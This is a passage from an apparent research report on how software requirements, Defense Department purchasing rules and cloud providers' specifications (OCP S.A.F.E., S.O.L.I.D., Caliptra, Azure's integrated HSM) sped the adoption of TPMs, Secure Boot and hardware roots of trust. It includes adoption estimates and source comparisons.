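At the earlier pace, Windows 11's share in StatCounter's data would have taken about two years to rise from 35.5% to 55%, so the deadline may have brought that level forward by about a year. This estimate is rough because many PCs bought early in the pandemic were also due for replacement by 2025. It also measures the spread of Windows 11 rather than of working TPMs, and many of the upgraded PCs already had a TPM turned on.

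Adoption was uneven after Microsoft extended the free updates in June 2026. On StatCounter, Windows 11's share fell by 0.96 percentage points in July, according to IT之家's *2026 年 7 月全球桌面 Windows 份额* (2026), and Windows 10's share held steady in August, according to WinFuture's *Windows 10 weiter stabil* (2026). Some owners may have decided to wait, but changes this small could also be noise. Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans* (2026) reported that Windows 11 was on over 70% of Windows PCs by October, five years after its release.

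### Battlefield 6

Electronic Arts (EA) used a much more direct penalty. In *SECURE BOOT INFORMATION* (2025), published on August 4, EA announced that *Battlefield 6* would require Secure Boot on PCs. Anyone who tried to start the game without it would see a message telling them to turn it on. EA applied the rule during the game's free public beta that month and kept it for the launch on October 10.

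EA required Secure Boot because some cheats load while Windows is starting, before the game's anti-cheat software can look for them. Secure Boot makes this harder. In *Battlefield 6 Update*, AntiCheatWard wrote for EA's anti-cheat team that Secure Boot was no "silver bullet", but that the team could trust certain signals only when it was on. EA's software therefore used Secure Boot, in addition to getting players to enable it.

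About a month after *Battlefield 6* launched, EA community manager EA_Leeuw posted that Secure Boot "adoption" rose from 62.5% to 92.5% during the open beta. Windows Central's *Successful disruption of the cheater community* interprets the second figure as the rate at the end of the beta. EA doesn't seem to have published a figure from before the beta, and it didn't say what group the percentages covered. They probably covered everyone who tried to start the game on a PC, since everyone who got to play had Secure Boot on.

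The rise could come from players turning on Secure Boot, from players giving up, or from both. Suppose 1,000 people tried the game at the start, 625 of them with Secure Boot on. If everyone stayed, 300 of the other 375 must have turned it on to bring the share to 92.5%. But the share would be almost the same if nobody turned it on and 324 of those 375 quit, leaving 625 out of 676. New players joining during the beta would complicate this. EA thanked players who turned on Secure Boot with a tank decal, so many clearly did, but the published figures don't show how many.

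The post-launch figure is defined differently. EA_Leeuw wrote that the share of PC players unable to activate Secure Boot was down to 1.5%. People who couldn't meet the requirement in August had little reason to buy the game in October and may not be counted, so the share of people who wanted to play but didn't have Secure Boot on may be higher.

Even if only part of the rise was real, it was very fast. EA reported that the share of PCs with Secure Boot on rose from 62.5% to 92.5% within a month. If the share had grown only through people replacing their PCs, at 18% a year, and every new PC had Secure Boot on, the same rise would have taken more than eight years. It would still have taken more than a year and a half if the PCs with Secure Boot off were always replaced first.

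EA may use the same approach for other features. The game's official system requirements also list TPM 2.0 and two Windows features, VBS and HVCI, which use the processor's virtualization to protect the core of the operating system. EA_Leeuw described these as requirements that EA would enforce when necessary, so players have unusually long notice but no enforcement date.

### Why the hardware had to come first

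EA could get results this quickly because Microsoft had required Secure Boot on certified PCs since 2012, and most gaming PCs in use in 2025 were made after that. A game with the same requirement in 2012 would have had almost no players because few PCs could have run it.

Servers show how little a software requirement could do without that earlier step. htxt.co.za reported that only 2.35% of physical servers in Lansweeper's 2022 audit supported TPM 2.0. If Microsoft had applied the Windows 11 rule to servers then, almost all of them would have failed to meet it.

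The 2.35% figure is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's 2020 statement that the hardware was pervasive on servers. Many servers may have been able to take a TPM that their buyers hadn't ordered, and others may have had one switched off.

### The costs

A software requirement creates work for PC owners and the people who answer their questions, whereas a rule for new PCs mostly creates work for manufacturers. Secure Boot can be confusing to enable. In one case described on Microsoft Learn, it appeared to be set up but stayed inactive until the user installed the default keys from the firmware menu. EA's customer support helped players with such problems, and the company was still working through unusual cases after launch.

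Some players couldn't comply with Battlefield 6's Secure Boot requirement. Craig, in *Battlefield 6's launch week was 98% cheater-free, EA reports*, wrote that some ran into faults and others had hardware too old to have Secure Boot. Kicevski (2025), in *Battlefield 6 Secure Boot Requirement Blocks Players After Beta, DICE/EA Respond*, reported that the game's technical director said it "sucks" that some PCs couldn't meet the requirement.

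Windows 11 excluded many more people. The IT company ControlUp found in a 2025 analysis, summarized by Particle.news, that 13% of business PCs and one in four consumer PCs lacked the processor, TPM or Secure Boot support for a direct upgrade. By then, Windows 11 had been out for four years and owners had already replaced many older machines.

The research firm Canalys warned in December 2023 that the end of Windows 10 support could send 240 million PCs to landfill, as TweakTown reported. There doesn't seem to be a count of the PCs actually thrown away because of the requirement. The extra years of security updates have probably delayed some waste, and high PC prices give owners another reason to keep their current ones.

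Keeping an old PC also weakens security. In 2021, Roel Decneut of Lansweeper warned in BetaNews that the hardware requirements might leave many devices at greater risk, because they would stay on an operating system without security fixes. In September 2026, Microsoft released fixes for 966 flaws, two of which attackers were already exploiting. Bissett pointed out that Windows 10 PCs outside the extended update program received none of these fixes.

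## US Department of Defense purchasing rules

Unlike Microsoft or EA, a government buyer can only withhold its own orders. The US Department of Defense began telling its branches to buy computers with TPMs in July 2007, when most business PCs already had one. On its own, the rule probably sped up adoption in the wider market by a few weeks at most. The department also took many years to decide what to do with the TPMs it was buying.

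### The 2007 memorandum

On July 3, 2007, John Grimes, the Department of Defense's chief information officer, issued a memorandum requiring all new servers, desktops, laptops and handheld organizers for the department to have TPM 1.2 or higher "where such technology is available". The memorandum, *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices*, is mainly about encrypting data on laptops and storage devices that staff might lose, and covers TPMs in one paragraph. An office that buys a machine without a TPM when one with a TPM was available has to justify this in writing to the official who approves the security of its systems.

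The rule took effect immediately, whereas PC makers had about 13 months to prepare for Secure Boot. Grimes could skip the notice period because he was asking only for hardware that makers already sold. The rule didn't apply to types of devices that didn't come with a TPM, so it couldn't force a maker to develop anything. At most, it could move orders from models without a TPM to models with one.

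The penalty was also mild. A maker that left out the TPM risked only losing a sale, and the department's own staff had to do the paperwork. The paragraph didn't require anyone to turn the TPM on.

Officials explained their reasons the following March in the Department of Defense's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2008). They expected many future software products to use TPMs, and many branches wanted to use them later to protect stored data. They also wrote that some military services already required TPMs, and that TPMs were readily available and usually standard on new equipment. Branches didn't have to add TPMs to older machines.

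Those answers suggest that the rule mostly followed the market. If Dell was already putting a TPM in a laptop, or the Army had already asked for one, the memorandum did not change that laptop.

### The Army's earlier rule

The Army was among the services that acted before the department did. In July 2006, it was weeks away from announcing that all its new computers would need TPM 1.2, according to Nextgov's *Army to require built-in security* (2006). It had already applied the requirement to a bulk purchase that March. Micki LaForgia, who directed the Army's small-computer purchasing program, said the Army didn't want to buy computers it would have to replace early.

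Ed Velez, the chief technology officer of an Army information systems office, said in Nextgov's *Army requires security hardware for all PCs* (2006) that the Army was "pre-positioned with the hardware" but hadn't fully integrated TPMs with its software. He said that the Army wouldn't add TPMs to older computers, and that the whole Defense Department might adopt the requirement if the Army succeeded.

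Buying early made sense because the military keeps its computers for years. If the Army kept each one for five years and bought only machines with TPMs from March 2006, all its computers would have them by early 2011. Waiting two years for better software would have delayed this until 2013. By 2006, a TPM added little or nothing to the price of a business PC, so the Army could afford to buy TPMs it might never use.

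### How common TPMs already were

By August 2007, makers were building TPMs into virtually all computers for corporate and government customers, according to Route Fifty's *Presumed sensitive*. Brian Berger, an executive at the TPM software company Wave Systems, said in the article that every PC maker the government dealt with included a TPM as standard. He compared complying with the rule to buying the next version of a commercial desktop or laptop. Wave benefited from making TPMs sound easy to buy, but the department's FAQ was largely consistent with Berger's account.

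The figures for TPM shipments are less consistent. They come from IDC, the trade press and companies that sold TPM products, and some count yearly shipments while others count the total to date. TechNewsWorld reported IDC's estimate that yearly shipments would rise from 8 million to 20 million, and other IDC figures place those two numbers in 2004 and 2005. The chipmaker Infineon (2009) quoted IDC's later figures, which include some servers. StateTech (2010) and Route Fifty (2013) gave totals to date, and Route Fifty's includes phones and car systems.

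| Date | Devices with TPMs | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 8 million | Shipments that year |
| 2005 | 20 million | Shipments that year, forecast |
| August 2007 | About 50 million | Total to date |
| 2008 | Nearly 80 million | Shipments that year |
| 2009 | Close to 100 million | Shipments that year, forecast |
| July 2010 | Almost 300 million | Total to date |
| February 2013 | About 600 million | Total to date, all devices |

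Berger's figure of 50 million may be too low. The Trusted Computing Group's *Replacing Vulnerable Software with Secure Hardware* estimated that makers had shipped over 70 million PCs with TPMs before Windows Vista began using the chips.

The table shows no obvious jump in shipments after the memorandum. Shipments more than doubled from 2004 to 2005, before the Army's first purchase under its rule. They then roughly quadrupled by 2008, and IDC expected growth of about 25% in 2009. The table has no yearly figures for 2006 or 2007, so a small effect would be hard to see.

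TPMs also spread more slowly than IDC had expected. In 2005, IDC predicted that half of all new PCs would have a TPM by 2007, according to Enterprise Systems Journal's *Q&A* (2005). But the 80 million systems that shipped with TPMs in 2008 equaled only about 30% of the 271.2 million PCs that Gartner counted in 2007, according to Computerworld's *Gartner* (2008). The true share for 2008 was probably a little lower, because the PC market grew that year and the 80 million included servers.

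IDC's forecast of over 250 million TPMs a year by 2010 was even further off. Based on the running totals, shipments averaged about 116 million a year between mid-2010 and early 2013, even with phones and cars included, so shipments in 2010 were probably less than half the forecast.

Both accounts can be right if TPMs were nearly universal in business PCs but rare in consumer PCs. The military bought mostly business models, so its rule applied mainly to the part of the market where TPMs were already more common.

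### How much of the market the department bought

There doesn't seem to be an official count of the department's yearly computer purchases. StrategyPage's *Procurement* (2009) reported, without giving a source, that the department had over six million computers, expected them to last five years, and bought over a million a year. For comparison, an article from U.S. Central Command cites Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn's figure of 7 million computing devices. Replacing a fifth of those each year would mean buying 1.4 million, though some may not have been PCs.

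The department bought 1.4 million PCs in 2007, about 0.5% of those sold worldwide and about 2% of the 64.2 million that Gartner counted as sold in the United States. It was a very large customer, but its own orders were too small to increase global adoption much.

The adoption formula gives a rough upper limit on the rule's direct effect. Suppose that 5% of the world's PCs had a TPM when the rule began, and that owners replaced 18% of PCs each year. If 30% of new PCs had a TPM without the rule, the installed share would reach 20% in about 5.1 years. If the department's purchases were typical of the market, the rule would add TPMs to the other 70% of them, about 980,000 PCs a year, and the installed share would reach 20% about six weeks sooner.

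But the department's purchases weren't typical. If only 5% of them would have lacked a TPM without the rule, it added about 70,000 TPMs a year, and the time saved falls to about three days. The 5% is a guess based on the market descriptions above. PC sales were also growing in 2007, which would shorten the waits both with and without the rule.

The rule may have mattered more inside the department. If 95% of new machines would have had a TPM anyway, the share of the department's fleet with one would have leveled off at 95% without the rule, and the rule could have raised it to 100% by about 2012. Full coverage could have helped anyone planning software for every military computer, since even a few machines without a TPM would have required a second system.

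### Whether makers responded to military demand

The rules could also spread TPMs beyond the military's own PCs. Most of those PCs were the same models that civilians bought, according to StrategyPage. If a maker added a TPM to a model to win an Army order, every other buyer of that model got one too.

To bring the 20% level forward by a full year through spillover, the rule would have had to lead makers to add TPMs to about 10 million extra PCs a year, about seven times as many PCs as the department bought.

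The timing makes this unlikely. Wave Systems' *Form 10-K* for 2007 dates the first TPM models from IBM, Intel and HP to 2003 or earlier, and Fujitsu's to 2004. By mid-2005, Dell, Gateway and Lenovo were selling them too. All seven companies therefore had TPM models before the Army's purchase in March 2006, and well before the department's memorandum.

Makers also had commercial reasons. In 2005, eWeek attributed the spread of TPMs to common standards, falling costs, Microsoft's plans for Vista, and security worries among businesses and consumers. Clain Anderson of Lenovo predicted that including a TPM would become cheaper than leaving it out. None of the makers quoted in the article mentioned military orders.

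Military demand could still have helped make the TPM standard on nearly all business PC models, rather than an option on some. That change happened between about 2005 and 2007, when the services were combining their orders. The Air Force bought more than 35,000 PCs in one round for $38 million (Route Fifty, *AF consolidated acquisition picks up steam*, 2005). By fiscal 2007, it had a standard configuration on over 317,000 computers (Department of Defense, *Implementation of Strategic Sourcing Initiatives*, 2008). The Army also began a consolidated buying program in 2005, partly to make sure its computers met its security standards (Defense Industry Daily, *US Army's Consolidated Buy for Computer Hardware*).

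Orders this large give a manufacturer a reason to simplify its product line around what the military wants. Thibadeau (2009), in slides for Wave Systems, listed Air Force and Army requirements for TPM 1.2 and claimed that virtually all business PCs had TPMs as standard. The slides don't show that the requirements caused this. If the military did influence manufacturers, it probably did so more through the services' bulk orders than through the 2007 memorandum.

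The department's purchasing rules also seem to have helped spread TPMs to other business PCs but not to consumer ones. Two and a half years after the Army's first purchase, most new PCs worldwide still had no TPM. New consumer models were covered only when Microsoft's requirement took effect in 2016.

### From buying TPMs to using them

The Army had expected TPMs to work with security features in Windows Vista, which used them mainly for BitLocker disk encryption. But although the department required TPMs, in March 2008 it told its branches in an FAQ not to use BitLocker for sensitive unclassified data on mobile devices, because BitLocker hadn't yet passed FIPS 140-2, the required federal test of encryption products. The department planned to allow BitLocker once it passed.

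Companies were also slow to use TPMs. Embedded Computing Design's *Building trust through strong digital identity* cites a February 2008 Aberdeen Group survey report, which found that businesses still knew relatively little about TPMs even though many of their computers had them. Dark Reading later reported that more than 500 million PCs had TPMs but that most large organizations still didn't use them. In 2013, Route Fifty described the government's pace of adoption as "at best — deliberate".

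The department kept the purchasing rule in its 2014 general cybersecurity policy, DoD Instruction 8500.01. NSA cited the instruction in 2023 when it advised agencies with national security systems to test new computers before accepting them. National security systems are those that handle classified information or are critical to military and intelligence work.

The test relies on platform certificates, which are signed records that tie a device or its parts to a manufacturer, model and serial number. Each company that works on the machine can add its own certificate. When the machine arrives, the buyer runs an automated check that validates the certificates using keys in the TPM. The check can reveal whether someone has swapped a part along the way, and it also confirms that the TPM is enabled and activated.

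NSA encouraged agencies to write the acceptance test into their contracts and return any machine that failed it to the factory as defective. This would be a much stronger penalty than the 2007 memorandum's written justification, because it would fall on the seller. It would also require the TPM to be on and working, not just present. However, agencies did not have to follow NSA's advice, and an acceptance test uses the TPM only when the machine arrives.

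In November 2024, more than 17 years after Grimes's memorandum, NSA published guidance on using TPMs after delivery, including to track equipment and check startup software. NSA analyst Zachary Blum said in the announcement that the guidance defined uses that had "long been undefined" (NSA, 2024). A department that replaces its computers every five years would have gone through about three generations between the memorandum and the guidance.

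Some branches probably used TPMs for disk encryption and user credentials long before 2024, though no public count seems to exist. But the department set no general deadline for using them.

### The encryption program

By contrast, the same 2007 memorandum required branches to encrypt all unclassified data on mobile devices unless the department had approved the data for public release. The requirement covered laptops and storage devices already in use as well as new ones.

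The department had arranged for encryption products to be available before it imposed the requirement. After a June 2006 White House directive on protecting sensitive data, the department formed a team that grew to include 20 defense organizations, 18 other federal agencies and NATO. The team agreed on technical requirements and surveyed the market. On June 18, 2007, about two weeks before Grimes issued the memorandum, the government awarded ten purchasing agreements covering nine encryption products. All nine products used encryption modules that had passed FIPS 140-2.

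Nextgov's *DOD expands encryption mandate* reported that branches generally had to buy through these agreements. The agreements had price tiers for 10,000, 33,000 and 100,000 users, with discounts of up to 85%, which gave branches a good reason to combine their orders. The Air Force tested the products and found no conflicts with the department's existing security software.

*Procurement initiative secures DOD computers, saves money* (Gilmore, 2008) reports that by December 2008, government agencies had bought about $112 million worth of products for about $19 million, a discount of about 83%. The savings of $93 million already exceeded the $73 million that officials had projected for five years. The real saving may be smaller, since large customers rarely pay list price. The total also covers many agencies besides the Department of Defense.

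The department set targets for branches to complete 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the work, and planned to have them report at each stage. Branches were supposed to report their progress by the end of 2007, but the department later asked for the data by January 31, and in March 2008 it still had not confirmed the dates for the four targets. The department had no central budget for the products, so each branch had to pay for them itself.

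There doesn't seem to be a public figure for how much of the data the branches had encrypted by the end, so the program's speed is unclear. It was still better designed than the TPM paragraph to get people to use a security feature. Branches knew which products to buy and what counted as finished, and the department could see who was behind. The TPM paragraph only required branches to include a TPM in their next order.

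Encryption software was also easier to adopt in one respect, because branches could install it on laptops they already had, while a TPM usually came only with a new computer. But branches had to pay for licenses and do the installation work, which they largely avoided under the TPM rule.

### The Clipper chip and post-quantum encryption

Federal purchases can fail to spread a feature when other customers dislike it. In April 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let the government keep a copy of each chip's key so that investigators with legal permission could listen in. The administration hoped that large government orders would lower the price and help make the chip a standard.

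AT&T built phone equipment around the Clipper chip, but private buyers had little reason to choose encryption that the government could unlock. In 1994, the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass the system that gave the government access. The Justice Department was the only major customer, and the project had effectively ended by 1996. TPMs had critics too, but companies didn't mind paying for a part that cost almost nothing and that they could leave switched off.

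NSA has since planned a more demanding purchasing rule for national security systems, requiring support for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. These computers could eventually break many of the encryption methods used today. NSA published a list of approved algorithms, CNSA 2.0, in September 2022. Under its guidance as of 2025, new products for these systems must support the algorithms from January 1, 2027, unless NSA makes an exception. By the end of 2030, agencies must phase out equipment that can't support the algorithms, and by the end of 2031 they must use them.

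This plan gives makers years of notice and sets separate dates for buying, replacing and using the technology, whereas the 2007 memorandum set only a date for buying TPMs. It is too early to measure how the 2027 deadline affects products for other customers. Some of the change will be hard to credit to NSA because browser makers and cloud companies had already begun adopting post-quantum encryption for their own reasons.

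## Cloud providers' purchasing specifications

Like the Department of Defense, a hyperscaler can refuse to buy a device that lacks a security feature. It also tests devices before buying them and runs them in its own data centers, so one company controls whether a feature is fitted, enabled and used. Since 2017, cloud companies have moved some of their private requirements into shared public specifications. These describe the requirements in detail but rarely give suppliers a deadline. No cloud company seems to publish how much of its fleet complies.

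### Azure's device reviews

IOActive's *A SAFE Journey to Selling Devices to Cloud and Datacenter Providers* (2023), written by a former chief security officer of Microsoft's Cloud and AI Security group, is the best public description of such a requirement. Before deploying a processor, drive or network card in its Azure cloud, Microsoft had staff and outside specialists try to break into the device and review its code. The supplier fixed the problems they found, and testing continued until the report was "clean". Azure bought only devices with clean reports.

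The author never saw a supplier get security right on the first or even the third attempt. IOActive sells security reviews, so it benefits from making them sound difficult. Still, Azure's test was much stricter than the Pentagon's TPM rule, because Azure could hold up an order over a flaw in a device's firmware.

Azure's rule had no single public deadline. A supplier had to pass the review before it could make a sale, so the time it had to prepare depended on how early it learned what the reviewers wanted. Other cloud companies run similar checks. Oracle, for example, has its own hackers test hardware it is considering buying from other companies.

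Azure struggled to keep up with checking thousands of devices from hundreds of suppliers, and every firmware update could introduce new flaws. Suppliers had to meet different but overlapping requirements for each customer. If five cloud companies each reviewed the same 1,000 devices twice a year, they would carry out 10,000 reviews, when 2,000 shared reviews would cover the same devices.

### Titan, Cerberus and the first shared specifications

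Google and Microsoft began with security chips for their own servers. Google designed its earliest Titan chips in 2014, according to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*. Titan gives a server a cryptographic identity and checks its firmware at startup and during updates.

Microsoft introduced a similar chip, Cerberus, in late 2017. Microsoft (2018) explained that Cerberus intercepts the processor's access to the flash memory that holds the firmware, so it can detect and stop unauthorized changes. Microsoft wanted to protect servers against tampering in the factory or in transit, and against its own administrators.

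A cloud company that designs its own circuit boards can add a separate chip like these without waiting for a processor maker to change anything. But drives, network cards and GPUs have their own firmware, and protecting it requires help from their manufacturers. Microsoft designed Cerberus so that it could extend to these devices, and contributed it to the Open Compute Project (OCP), a nonprofit through which companies share data-center hardware designs.

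In late 2020, the Open Compute Project (OCP) released its first root-of-trust specifications. *OCP Security Announces Version 1.0 Specs for Root of Trust* describes a main root of trust for the server and another on every peripheral. Each device first checks its own firmware. The main root of trust then requests signed measurements from every peripheral and compares them with the owner's policy.

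The Open Compute Project (OCP) planned to let suppliers claim bronze, silver or gold security badges from 2021. Bronze required attestation and firmware checks at startup, while gold also required open-source firmware for the root of trust. OCP's announcement didn't name any buyer that would refuse products without a badge, so at that point the specifications served more as shared terms for describing security features than as a mandate.

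### Sharing the reviews

Microsoft, Google and OCP introduced the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) program in October 2023 to reduce duplicated reviews. Until then, the results of a review usually stayed with the cloud company that had ordered it, according to *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog. Under S.A.F.E., the device maker goes to an OCP-approved reviewer, and every customer can use the result.

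Tetrel's *Open Compute Project*, a page by one of these reviewers, describes three possible scopes. The narrowest covers attacks from outside the device, for example through its ports or external memory. The next adds attacks on the connections between its internal parts. The widest also covers physical attacks, such as disturbing a chip until it makes a mistake or measuring signals that reveal its keys.

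The reviewer first gives the device maker a full private report. Once the maker has fixed the problems, the reviewer can check the fixes and sign a short, machine-readable report. Cloud companies can then use the short report to decide whether to deploy the device, and have less need to review it themselves.

S.A.F.E. has no pass mark, so buyers decide which flaws they will accept. According to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, makers can delay or withhold a report and still share the findings privately with cloud customers. The published reports therefore probably cover better products than average, and they can't show how many devices a cloud company turned down.

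AI chips were part of the program from the start. AMD was one of the first companies to try a short public report, for its MI300X AI accelerators. The memory maker SK hynix published one for a data-center drive.

### What S.O.L.I.D. asks of AI accelerators

S.A.F.E. defined how device makers get a review but not what they should build. OCP added requirements for the devices themselves on January 27, 2026, with version 1.0 of S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices). Tetrel describes S.O.L.I.D. as the minimum that cloud companies expect. Makers declare which requirements they meet, and the S.A.F.E. reviewer checks the declaration.

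Hummel (2026), in *Requirements*, requires a S.A.F.E. review and requires the maker to publish the short report. A product can still have known vulnerabilities, and customers assess each one based on how they plan to use the device and whether other protections would limit the damage. This is more flexible than Azure's earlier demand for a clean report, at least as IOActive described that demand.

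The rules for an accelerator depend on where it sits. According to the list of product types, also by Hummel, an accelerator inside a server must meet the general requirements plus those for memory and roots of trust. These include the following:

- The maker signs all production firmware with a method designed to withstand quantum computers, and the device refuses to go back to older versions.
- A root of trust measures everything that affects security, including settings and whether debugging is on, and the device provides these measurements on request.
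- Customers who share the accelerator can't see each other's data, and the operator can erase all user data between customers.
- The root of trust resists physical attempts to extract its secrets.

Servers and other complete platforms also need a dedicated root of trust, preferably Caliptra. This preference applies to an accelerator only if it is outside a server, as some large assemblies of connected GPUs are. A GPU card that goes inside a server needs a root of trust, but its maker can choose any design.

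S.O.L.I.D. sets no compliance date or penalty. It becomes a mandate only when a cloud company makes it a condition of an order. Some of it may also have been impossible to meet at first, because it requires version 1.5 or later of SPDM, the standard that devices use to exchange measurements. In August 2026, CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed a conference talk about a feature whose developers still hoped to get it into version 1.5, which suggests that version 1.5 wasn't finished.

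The requirements also extend a government rule to commercial purchasing. S.O.L.I.D. applies the NSA's CNSA 2.0 list of algorithms wherever a device uses public-key cryptography. If cloud companies enforce this, suppliers will have to support those algorithms to sell to a market much larger than national security systems.

Publishing requirements early could save suppliers a lot of time. *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a Semiconductor Engineering article that promotes a review service from the test company Keysight, says accelerator makers often discovered security requirements only when a customer tested the finished product. By then, adding a missing feature could be expensive or impossible. The article recommends a first review before engineers write any code or send the chip to be manufactured.

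Suppliers may not follow even a clear requirement. Memory modules contain a small chip that describes their settings, and an attacker who overwrites it can stop a server from starting. Hummel writes that relying on suppliers to lock this chip "has been unreliable in the past", so S.O.L.I.D. recommends that the server lock it at startup. Cloud companies can make such changes themselves because they control the servers' startup software.

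### Why AMD wanted one root of trust

By 2022, Microsoft, Google and the server makers HPE and Dell all used a separate chip as the root of trust for a whole server, according to SemiAnalysis's *Caliptra – First Open-Source Silicon Going Into All Datacenter Chips* (2022). No standard design existed for a root of trust inside each processor, and Microsoft and Google wanted different designs, both in their own chips and in those they bought.

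This was difficult for AMD because a chip maker can't cheaply produce a different processor for each customer, and including two roots of trust would mean designing and testing both. As SemiAnalysis understood it, AMD took the two sets of requests and tried to bring its customers together. The three companies developed Caliptra, and Nvidia joined them.

Microsoft also had operational reasons to want a common design. Slides from Hot Chips (2023), a processor design conference, call the variety of existing roots of trust a "massive drain" on operations and customer experience. When components report their state in different formats, or not at all, the cloud company has to build separate tools and procedures for each.

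According to CHIPS Alliance, anyone can contribute to Caliptra or build it into a chip, but the founding companies, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, still decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. If each has one vote, Microsoft and Google need the support of AMD or Nvidia. Suppliers therefore have much more say over Caliptra than PC makers had over Microsoft's certification rules.

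### What Caliptra measures and signs

Caliptra records a chip's startup code and settings, including whether debugging is on. It can prove only which firmware the chip loaded, not whether that firmware is free of bugs.

The proof depends on keeping signing keys away from software. Caliptra derives the keys partly from measurements of its own firmware, so altered firmware would produce different keys. The keys stay in a hardware vault, and firmware can request operations that use them but can't read them. Firmware can add measurements to the record but can't erase earlier ones. When firmware requests a signature on the record, the hardware selects the key and signs the current values.

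In *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* (October 2022), Russinovich presented Caliptra's attestation as a way for cloud customers to check the hardware that handles their private data. Caliptra was designed for GPUs and other accelerators as well as ordinary processors.

Version 1.0 mainly handled identity and measurement. Later versions can also check the manufacturer's signature on firmware, help a damaged device recover, and manage the keys of encrypted drives.

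| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Public announcement, with version 0.5 of the specification |
| August 2023 | Planned release of the main hardware design |
| February 2024 | Version 1.0 |
| September 2024 | Version 1.1, with bug fixes |
| April 2025 | Version 2.0, with encryption designed to withstand quantum computers |
| September–October 2025 | Version 2.1, with key management for storage drives |
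| August 2026 | Work under way on version 2.2 |

Caliptra takes up little space. In 2022, an engineer on the project told SemiAnalysis that it needed well under one square millimeter on a chip made with 7-nanometer technology. Large data-center processors cover hundreds of square millimeters. The design has since grown. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) puts the complete subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates, the basic building blocks of a digital circuit. About 62% of the logic is for cryptography, and the engine for quantum-resistant encryption takes up nearly a third.

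Timing is probably a bigger obstacle than size. A chip maker has to connect Caliptra to the rest of the processor and test the combination before the design goes to the factory. If it misses that deadline, it usually has to wait for the next chip.

### Which chips contain Caliptra

In 2022, SemiAnalysis reported that Microsoft and Google aimed to have Caliptra in their own chips in 2024, with AMD following soon after. That schedule was tight because Caliptra 1.0 came out only in February 2024, and chips commonly need a year or more to go from a finished design to large-scale production. A chip that reached data centers in 2024 would probably have used an earlier version of Caliptra.

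There is some evidence that Google now uses Caliptra. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture* lists it, alongside Titan, among the components that protect Google's servers. It describes Caliptra as providing an identity and attestation for each chip package, but doesn't specify which chips have it.

Axiado, which makes a security and management chip for servers, says it has demonstrated its implementation of Caliptra in cloud servers with two generations of AMD processors. Caliptra is in Axiado's chip, so the demonstration doesn't show that AMD's processors also contain it.

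The evidence that AI accelerators use Caliptra is weaker. AMD's 2026 description of the MI455X accelerator's security features includes a root of trust that supports SPDM but does not mention Caliptra. TechBriefly's *Google details Ironwood TPU for large scale inference* (2025) says that Google's Ironwood AI chip has a root of trust, which may or may not be Caliptra. As of late 2026, there seems to be no public confirmation that any particular AI accelerator on the market contains Caliptra.

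Some reports of Caliptra's adoption claim more than the evidence supports. Briefly's *Microsoft shows off custom silicon keeping Azure on lockdown*, a summary of an article in The Register, says that Caliptra 2.0 was standard in Azure's 2025 fleet. The claim isn't in the slides from Microsoft's talk, and it is unlikely to be true because version 2.0 was released only that April. Microsoft's own claim was vaguer. In *Caliptra 2.1*, Bryankel (2025) wrote of "broad adoption" since version 1.0 without naming any chips.

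Caliptra's trademark might eventually make adoption easier to count, because makers need an audit to use the name. But anyone can build the open design into a chip without advertising it, so a complete list of licensed products could still omit some chips that use it.

### Whether Microsoft and Google require it

In a 2022 report based on conversations with engineers at an OCP event, SemiAnalysis said it expected Microsoft and Google to require Caliptra in all processors, network chips, and memory and storage controllers for their data centers. If they did, almost every major supplier of data-center chips would have to include it.

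The public documents since then don't fully confirm this. The CHIPS Alliance specification describes functions that every device in a cloud platform "must" have, but it is a technical document and doesn't commit anyone to refusing a purchase. S.O.L.I.D., published more than three years after the SemiAnalysis report, only calls Caliptra "preferable", and only for platforms.

Microsoft and Google may have stricter terms in their private contracts. They may also have postponed the requirement because suppliers weren't ready, or accepted other roots of trust that provide the same measurements. Without seeing the contracts, we can't tell whether the requirement has a binding date, which chips it covers, or how often the companies grant exceptions. A threat not to buy is less believable when a cloud company badly needs a particular chip, as it often does with AI accelerators.

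The baseline is also hard to estimate, because chip makers had reasons to add some kind of root of trust anyway. Business and government customers, too, want protection against tampered firmware. Caliptra may therefore have affected which design chip makers chose more than whether they included a root of trust.

### The security chip Microsoft installs itself

Microsoft moved faster with the Azure Integrated HSM, which it designed and installed in its own servers. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without revealing them to other software. Cloud companies usually keep these modules in central clusters that servers contact over the network. This adds delay, and the clusters have to grow along with the rest of the cloud.

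Microsoft's chip puts a module in each server. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft Azure Hardware Security to Help Thwart the World's 3rd Largest GDP* (2025) points out that this changes the design problem. Microsoft can size a central cluster for many servers at once, but the chip must have enough capacity for one server while staying small and using little power.

In late 2024, Microsoft said it would put the chip in every new server in its data centers beginning in 2025, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Ignite 2024* (2024). Kelly's slides from August 2025 say it was "Deployed in all new Azure servers in 2025". Microsoft therefore took at most about a year from the public announcement to use the chip in all new servers. The full project took longer, because Microsoft had designed the chip before announcing it.

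Microsoft could do this quickly because it controlled both the chip and the servers. It didn't have to agree on a standard with Google or persuade a processor maker to change a design. Caliptra has to be built into other companies' chips, and nearly four years after its announcement there was still no public count of the chips that included it.

TechRadar's *Who says crime doesn't pay* (2025) overstated Microsoft's progress by reporting that the module was in every Azure server. Microsoft had claimed this only for new servers. If Azure retires a sixth of its servers each year and the total number stays the same, the adoption formula puts the module in about 15% of servers after one year and 28% after two. If the total instead grows at a yearly rate of 30%, those shares rise to 37% and 61%. Microsoft doesn't seem to publish the figures needed to choose between these cases.

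Microsoft's new servers have contained the module since 2025, but customers apparently had to wait to use it, though Microsoft may have used it internally in the meantime. In 2026, Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency* announced that customers would be able to use the module within weeks, on the newest generation of Azure virtual machines.

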